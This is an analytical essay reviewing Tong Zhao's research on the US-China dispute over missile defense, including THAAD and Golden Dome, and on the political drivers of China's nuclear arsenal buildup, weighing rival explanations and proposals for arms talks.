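Some Chinese experts made another, more serious argument. They calculated that the radar could observe Chinese missiles releasing their warheads and decoys early in flight, which would help the interceptors in Alaska distinguish between the two. Zhao finds the worry understandable but thinks these experts misunderstood what making that distinction requires. He cites a US Army study which found that a radar must be sensitive enough to detect tiny motions of the target, and he sees no evidence that this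 one is.

Correcting the technical errors might not have ended the dispute, because many Chinese experts cared at least as much about alliances. They feared that linking American, Japanese and South Korean sensors would lay the groundwork for a three-way alliance. Zou Zhibo of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned colleagues that if they overrated the military value of such systems, they might overlook the American intentions behind them. Washington and Seoul could not tell which complaint to address. Some senior American officials made things worse by trying to use China's anxiety about THAAD to get Beijing to impose more sanctions on North Korea. To Beijing, this looked like an admission that the system did threaten China.

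By the end, each side thought the other was lying. Chinese officials believed Washington knew the radar harmed China, and American officials believed Beijing knew it did not. Zhao suspects that nationalism discouraged Chinese specialists from correcting popular claims. The episode is good evidence for his thesis that technical errors can harden into beliefs about motive, but weaker evidence that technical talks would have prevented the dispute.

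### Proposals for narrowing the gap

Zhao says China should first decide what worries it about US missile defense. He wants its planners to use one consistent method for judging how many weapons would survive a first strike, how well American defenses would have to work to matter, and how many warheads must get through. They could keep the numbers secret. He also wants China to explain what its theater nuclear missiles are for, because nobody can discuss how theater defenses affect those missiles without knowing their purpose.

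Zhao asks the United States to study whether it can separate theater from homeland defenses, and defenses against North Korea from those that threaten China, and to include Chinese experts at the unclassified level. His boldest proposal is an American promise, or at least a private understanding, not to use nuclear weapons first against China. The scenario China fears most begins with an American first strike, so the interceptors would matter much less if Beijing believed the promise. But Beijing could not verify it, and analysts who think Washington hides the purpose of its interceptors have little reason to trust such a promise. Zhao replies that even a declaration would help, because China has long asked for one.

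Zhao wants technical experts from the two countries to do joint studies with public data, including one on North Korea's missiles, which Chinese experts tend to rate less highly than Americans do. The studies should come early, because a calculation is unlikely to change a leader's mind once it is made up. He admits that some of the ambiguities may have no solution, but hopes that agreeing on this would at least make each side less ready to assume malice.

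Both sides see past experience as a reason not to hold such talks. Americans remember that President Obama cancelled a planned interceptor site in Poland and a more advanced version of the SM-3, and that Russia kept complaining. Chinese experts conclude that if even Russia could not get its concerns addressed, China has no chance. Zhao points out that the United States did change its plans, partly because of Russian objections. That is a fair reply to the Chinese experts, but it gives American officials no reason to make further concessions.

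### China as a builder of missile defenses

In 2023 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published a second paper by Zhao, *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*. Its main new topic is China's own interest in missile defense, which he had set aside in 2020 as too modest to matter. He expects China to protect a few key places first, such as the capital, command centres and missile fields, and suggests that it may have packed its new silos closely together partly to make them easier to defend. Chinese strategists want to keep the option of building more defenses, and Zhao tells them that this weakens their case for limits on American systems. Asia Times has since reported that China has a working prototype of a missile shield, but its article relies on a newspaper report that leaves the prototype's capability unclear.

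Because both countries are developing missile defenses, a trade is possible. Zhao suggests that Washington could limit some types of deployed defenses if Beijing declared a ceiling on its nuclear stockpile. As a first step, each could brief the other on what it plans to buy over a set period.

Zhao also has better technical evidence than he had in 2020. The United States hit a long-range target with an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor in November 2020, and Chinese experts feared that ships near China could use the interceptor to shoot down Chinese missiles on the way up. Jaganath Sankaran, of the University of Texas at Austin, modelled this and found that the interceptor is too slow, even when launched from just off the Chinese coast. It could reach Chinese missiles only as they came down, and only from positions near the American coasts. The US Navy would have to bring home many ships it needs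 elsewhere, and China would see them move. A joint study might change minds on a question like this.

Some Chinese fears seem impossible for any study to allay. Experts at one of China's main rocket companies cited a simulation in which Starlink, the commercial internet satellite network, stopped more than 350 long-range missiles without a failure. Zhao treats this as a misunderstanding and proposes a moratorium on space-based interceptors to address both exaggerated and reasonable fears.

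### Would China build up anyway?

Zhao, who knows many Chinese experts, says they sincerely fear US missile defense, though they may be wrong about the technology. Some American experts think instead that Beijing knows the United States can't neutralise its deterrent and doesn't intend to, so its protests must serve some political purpose. Zhao calls this inaccurate, and the variety of the Chinese experts' mistakes supports him, since a coordinated propaganda line would probably be more consistent. But their sincerity doesn't explain why Xi decided on the buildup, which he did without involving most of them.

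Another objection is that China's fear is real but does not drive the buildup. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes a senior American arms control official who told a UN conference that China had expanded its arsenal "deliberately, and without constraint". Zhao concedes that China has not shown a convincing link between American defenses and its own modernisation, and that it may have to explain how hundreds of new silos were a proportionate response to a system that had only 44 interceptors after decades of work.

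The pressure for a larger arsenal was public before foreign researchers found the silos. In *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile Defense*, Zhao (2020) describes an open debate in China about the size of the arsenal. Hu Xijin, the editor of the newspaper *Global Times*, was prominent in that debate and wanted 1,000 warheads. Missile defense probably contributed to the pressure only by giving people like Hu an argument. An American concession could remove that argument without changing what they want.

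### Golden Dome

In 2023 Zhao saw no sign that Washington would direct its homeland defenses against China, and he thought it unlikely to choose space-based interceptors. Both judgements were out of date within two years. On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered a new national missile shield against attacks by major powers as well as rogue states. In May he presented it as Golden Dome, to be finished by the end of 2029, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China’s Responses to the U.S. “Golden Dome” Missile Defense Initiative*. The plan had one layer of weapons on satellites and three on land, according to leaked briefing slides reported by The Washington Times (2025).

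This removes much of the old ambiguity about American aims, in the way Chinese analysts had feared. Wu predicted in 2017 that Washington would use North Korea as an excuse to develop the technology and then use it against China and Russia. He was right about the outcome, though a change of president explains it at least as well as a long-held plan. The United States also could not easily confine such a system to North Korea. Interceptors in low orbit circle the whole Earth, and China's new silo fields lie at about the same latitude as North Korea, so interceptors that pass over one will also pass over the other.

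China said the Golden Dome plan announced in May 2025 had "strong offensive implications" (CBS News, *China says Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defense plan increases risk*). Earlier that month, China and Russia had jointly accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). Xi and Putin criticised the plan again when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*). Zhao told the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2025 that China and Russia see interceptors in space as no different from offensive weapons, because a better-protected United States might act more aggressively (quoted on Lightnews, a copy of his social media feed).

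American opinion on Golden Dome is divided. Zhang (2025), in *Golden Dome*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, defends the missile shield as an answer to Chinese space weapons, including a missile that travels partly in orbit. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, oppose it, and Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that it could start an arms race without providing the promised protection. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* predicts that China will mainly do more of what it already does, such as adding warheads. If so, it will be hard to tell a Chinese reaction to Golden Dome from a buildup that would have happened anyway.

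The remedies have become harder to apply. A moratorium on space interceptors would now require the United States to give up part of a presidential programme. Zhao reported in 2024 that Chinese officials want to repair the political relationship before they discuss nuclear issues. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, he still counts missile defense among the perception gaps but sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon. He puts more emphasis on each government examining whether its policies fit its stated aim of preventing nuclear war.

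In early December 2026, China reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite (Novelly 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Zhao warned in 2023 that American interceptors in orbit could push China to pursue anti-satellite weapons more aggressively. The test fits his warning, but China has wanted such weapons for other reasons too, and it probably had to start work on this one well before Golden Dome's design was clear.

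## Why China is building more nuclear weapons

American missile defense explains at most part of the growth in China's nuclear arsenal, which was well under way before President Trump announced Golden Dome. Since 2021 Zhao has looked to Chinese politics for the rest of the explanation. He now argues that Xi Jinping wants a larger arsenal mainly because he believes it will make the United States treat China with more respect, and that few people in the Chinese system can question that belief. Other analysts think China is reacting to American weapons or preparing for a war over Taiwan.

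### How fast the arsenal has grown

China's arsenal has either nearly doubled or nearly tripled since 2020, depending on the starting figure. Zhao's 2020 report used a total of about 320 warheads. The Pentagon's estimate for the same year, which Zhao gives in his lecture slides, was in the low 200s, and its estimate for 2023 was 500. *U.S. Enters Unprecedented Three-Way Nuclear Rivalry With China and Russia*, a November *Wall Street Journal* article (Chin and Mandhana, 2026), put the total at around 600, the same as the Federation of American Scientists' estimate for 2026.

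The Pentagon has forecast that China will have 700 warheads in 2027, 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. Estimates suggest that China added almost 300 warheads between 2020 and 2023 but only about 100 in the next three years. To reach 1,000 in 2030, it would need to add about 100 a year from now on. These estimates come from different organisations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the forecast requires faster growth than China has recently managed. One limit is the supply of uranium and plutonium for warheads. Chin and Mandhana describe a uranium enrichment plant nearing completion in Sichuan province, which some American researchers think will end a four-decade pause in making such material for weapons. If they are right, the 2030 forecast is more plausible.

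In 2021, foreign researchers found three large fields of missile silos under construction in China. The country has built more than 300 new silos for intercontinental missiles. Chinese state media said the structures were windmills. Officials later denied any significant expansion and said China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". In *Political Drivers*, Zhao remarks that it is hard to see how enlarging the arsenal makes it safer.

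China is also changing how quickly it could fire. Zhao's slides describe a move from low alert towards rapid response, and possibly to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This would suit the silos, since an enemy knows where they are. It would also require reliable early warning and keeping warheads on missiles in peacetime, a practice China has traditionally avoided. Launch on warning is consistent with no first use if the warning is correct, but if China fired on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

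China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and foreign experts worry that Washington might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. Zhao reports that some Chinese experts blame this risk on America's own readiness to launch under attack. By that reasoning, China will run the same risk of misreading an attack if it adopts the same posture.

### Zhao's explanation

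Zhao argues that military need cannot explain the speed and scale of the buildup. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983, or after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defenses. American defenses have since improved gradually and fairly predictably. Silos are also an odd answer to missile defense, because China could have spent the money on manoeuvrable missiles, better decoys, or weapons that approach from directions the interceptors cover poorly. Russia, which has the same worry, mostly developed new kinds of delivery system, though Zhao concedes that Russia already had a large arsenal and a treaty limiting it.

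He also takes Beijing's official denials of the buildup as evidence that American weapons did not cause it. If they had, he argues, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. But elsewhere in the same report he says Beijing denied the buildup to deflect international pressure and buy time. A government reacting to American weapons would have had those motives too, so the denials are weak evidence either way.

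Zhao bases his explanation on what Xi has said about nuclear weapons. According to Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, Xi told missile officers in 2012 that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles, an order Zhao thinks is significant. Xi also praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first even when it had to "tighten its belt". This account, published in 2014, is second-hand, but the missile force later adopted the same ideas as official language. Its mission now includes "strategic counterbalance", which Zhao takes to mean using the arsenal both to deter attack and to make the United States more accommodating in general.

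Earlier leaders also valued the bomb for the status it gave China. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without it China could not be called a major power with significant influence. Yet Deng kept the arsenal small, so status alone cannot explain why it is growing now. Zhao argues that Xi expected American hostility to increase as China closed the gap in power, and wanted more military strength before that happened. Xi's assertive policies then alarmed Western governments, and their reaction seemed to prove him right. China can also afford far more than it could under Deng.

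Zhao traces the decision to December 2012, when Xi asked for a "powerful" missile force, a word his predecessors rarely used for it. Xi made it a full military service in 2015 and told it to speed up in 2016. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China's international environment was the worst since 1989. The party's next five-year plan called for "high-level strategic deterrent" systems, and in March 2021 Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" building them. In his Foreign Affairs essay, *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), Zhao adds that in March 2026 China promised to "strengthen and enlarge" its deterrent. This sequence is good evidence that Xi wanted a stronger force before the worst of the quarrel with Washington, but weaker evidence of why, since "powerful" is compatible with any motive.

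China's choice of silos is consistent with its leader wanting to expand the arsenal quickly. China can build silos much faster than submarines or bombers, though mobile missiles are harder to destroy. Zhao compares this choice with Mao's decision in 1964 to test a nuclear device as soon as it was ready. Waiting until China had a usable weapon would have left the programme exposed for less time, but Mao said the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people".

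Some senior civilian experts doubted that China should invest heavily in silos, especially for missiles with several warheads each, but they lost the argument and stopped objecting. Officials who must show absolute loyalty tend to do more than they think Xi wants, because doing less is dangerous. Zhao compares this with the Zero COVID policy, which public health experts could not challenge once Xi had endorsed it. The 2026 essay adds that Xi's purges of the missile force have made generals less willing to support anything politically risky, such as arms control.

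In Zhao's account, Xi gives only general instructions, so the armed forces choose most of the weapons. Military needs therefore shape what China buys more than they explain why it decided to buy so much. Some weapons help China to retaliate after an attack, some would be useful in a regional nuclear exchange, and some seem intended mainly to impress. The missile force now speaks of "strategic decisive victory", yet Zhao has found little sign that anyone has worked out what winning a nuclear war would involve.

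Zhao infers that China's leadership makes its nuclear decisions one step at a time. He does not think it has secretly decided to match the American arsenal. Senior officers still speak of "asymmetrical" counterbalancing and "selective development". If Zhao is right, foreign governments may still be able to influence the next step.

### What he changed

Most of these ideas appear in Zhao's earlier work, but with different emphasis. Zhao (2019), in *What the United States Can do to Stabilize its Nuclear Relationship*, called the United States the most important external influence on China's nuclear policy. In 2020 he was already worried about nationalist pressure for a larger arsenal. In an article that May, he warned that more nuclear weapons might bring China fear instead of the respect that many Chinese people expected. By September, Zhao (2020) was advising foreign leaders to raise arms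 control directly with Xi, because China's arms control experts were scattered and had little say.

After the discovery of the silos, Zhao wrote an essay for *The New York Times*. Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Alum Writes Times Opinion Piece on Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* summarises its thesis as being that China wants the United States to recognise mutual vulnerability, a fairly traditional nuclear aim. But the essay, which Asharq Al-Awsat republished, also said that Chinese officials believed American pressure over human rights, Hong Kong and Taiwan was meant to destabilise their government. By 2024 this political fear was central to Zhao's explanation, and he treated mutual vulnerability mostly as the goal of experts whom Xi did not need to consult.

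Zhao also changed his mind about where the pressure for a buildup came from. In 2020 it seemed to come from below, from nationalists who wanted more weapons than the government had. In his 2024 account, Xi had started the process years earlier, and his preferences made the experts' debate irrelevant. Hu Xijin's public demand for 1,000 warheads then seems to have reflected what Xi already wanted more than it caused the buildup.

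### The rival explanations

Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) argue in *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* that American strategy is fuelling the growth of China's arsenal. They adapted the essay from a longer article on what they call an "entangled security dilemma". Li Bin and Wu Riqiang (2024), two leading Chinese nuclear experts, have also studied the long-term effects of American efforts to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war. A paper from the Center for European Policy Analysis concludes that changes in America's nuclear posture have influenced the buildup more than changes in Russia's, but this comparison does not settle whether American weapons matter more than Xi's beliefs.

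Zhao himself supplies much of the evidence for this explanation. Besides the better warheads and surveillance he mentioned in 2020, he points out that in 2019 the United States left the treaty that had stopped it from deploying land-based intermediate-range missiles. He writes that missile defenses, precise conventional weapons, cyber weapons, remote sensing and artificial intelligence now threaten nuclear forces far more than such technologies did in the Cold War. He also admits that silos are a reasonable defence against a first strike. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 300 silos will use up 600 warheads.

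Zhao's historical argument is also weaker than it looks. China was much poorer in 1983 and 2002 than it is now, so its restraint then does not show that it felt safe. He also argues that worse relations should not have changed Chinese planners' calculations, because they had always assumed America was willing to attempt a disarming strike. He is right about American intentions, but better sensors and more accurate missiles reduce the number of Chinese weapons that would survive a strike, whatever Washington intends. Zhao's stronger reply is that Chinese experts knew about these improvements and still thought modest modernisation would be enough.

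Many American officials and analysts worry more about Taiwan. They think a large Chinese arsenal would discourage the United States from threatening to use nuclear weapons, which would leave China freer to fight a conventional war. Cronin and Tsujihiro warn in *Trump-Xi Summit’s Nuclear Shadow over Asia*, a Hudson Institute commentary, that future Chinese leaders may wrongly think technological superiority lets them control escalation. Pacific Forum lists regional dominance among the possible motives for the buildup.

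There is also evidence for this explanation. Xi has told the armed forces to be ready for a Taiwan conflict by 2027. Chinese military writings that became public in the mid-2000s discuss "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold", which means threatening to use nuclear weapons in response to major conventional attacks. Zhao thinks the missile force sees such a threat as compatible with no first use as long as China does not actually use nuclear weapons first. He also reports that many Chinese experts believe President Putin's nuclear threats limited Western help for Ukraine.

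Zhao doubts that China would use nuclear weapons first over Taiwan. Chinese strategists increasingly expect to win a conventional war near their coast, and are more afraid that a losing United States would turn to a limited nuclear strike. Some American statements encourage that fear. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, on the need for "rationally employable, limited options". China may therefore want accurate regional weapons to answer a limited strike in kind. Zhao already warned in his 2022 paper on mutual vulnerability that pursuing this ability would make the nuclear competition much harder to contain. A country that wants an answer to every kind of limited attack must keep adjusting to the other side's plans, whereas it can roughly calculate what it needs to retaliate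 against cities.

Zhao points out that more than 300 silos for intercontinental missiles have no direct role in managing a regional exchange. This is a good objection to the claim that Taiwan war plans explain the whole buildup. It is weaker against the theory that China wants a nuclear shield, because missiles that can reach American cities are what China would want to discourage American escalation. In his 2026 essay, Zhao says that China's strategy for a major war relies on conventional superiority, with nuclear weapons to deter American nuclear use, which is close to the shield theory. It is still disputed whether the shield was the reason for the buildup or a use the armed forces later found for it.

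China's future choices could help distinguish between these explanations. If China is mainly reacting to American weapons, it is likely to favour mobile missiles and ways to get past missile defences, and to slow its build-up if Washington accepts limits on its own programmes. If Taiwan is the main reason, China is likely to build many more short-range nuclear weapons, hold joint exercises between nuclear and conventional forces, and make nuclear threats during a crisis in the strait. Zhao's account would gain support if China kept adding highly visible weapons with no clear military task even after the United States showed restraint.

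A change in political relations would be a less useful test of Zhao's theory. In 2024 he predicted that continued American hostility would persuade Beijing that it needed an even larger arsenal. In 2026 he wrote that Washington had become more cautious over Taiwan and more interested in business deals, and that Beijing took this as proof that the buildup was working. Both reactions are psychologically plausible, but if hostility and accommodation both encourage China to build, further growth after either one cannot show that Zhao is right.

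### Talks and Zhao's advice

Official nuclear talks have been brief. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss arms control, but in July 2024 China suspended the talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. China announced the suspension on the day the Carnegie Endowment published *Political Drivers*, which warned that Beijing put the political relationship first.

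New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Zhao says Washington let it lapse because it did not want limits that left out China, while Perry World House also blames Russia's war in Ukraine. President Trump then suggested a better agreement that would include China. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports that he also threatened to resume nuclear testing, accusing China of a secret test in 2020, which China denied. Peach (2026) notes in the bulletin of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that he had already ordered new tests in October 2025. China usually answers proposals for limits by saying that it has far fewer weapons than the United States. Zhao told a briefing in March that Beijing had little reason to agree, since American actions towards Venezuela,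 Iran and Greenland had reduced the international pressure on China.

The year's summits gave the subject more attention but produced conflicting accounts. Before the Beijing meeting in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the leaders could more usefully discuss how artificial intelligence might cause nuclear escalation. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed nuclear arms control. But the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out that the White House's account concentrated on trade, and China's on a broad strategic understanding. Trump also planned to raise arms control with Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. In *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, a Belfer Center commentary, Zhang (2026) thought the meeting could begin work towards a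 three-way agreement.

Zhao's advice has become more specific. In 2024 he wanted the two governments to negotiate general principles of behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 and the wider blocs did at Helsinki in 1975. In *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion*, he proposed that both governments promise not to change the territorial status quo in Asia by force. This would address the political quarrel directly, but Beijing would have to give up the option of invading Taiwan, which it considers part of China, and a Chinese leader could hardly accept that as a first step.

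In the 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, he suggested a narrower conversation about what would convince each side that the other would not use nuclear weapons first. If that went well, Washington could offer to limit its short-range nuclear weapons in Asia in return for limits on China's. This approach has a better chance because it deals with the weapons most likely to start a nuclear exchange and lets Xi present the talks as an extension of China's own no-first-use policy. The DF-26 missile would be hard to limit because China has not said how many have nuclear roles, and crews can reportedly change the warheads in the field, so even an honest declaration could be out of date within hours.
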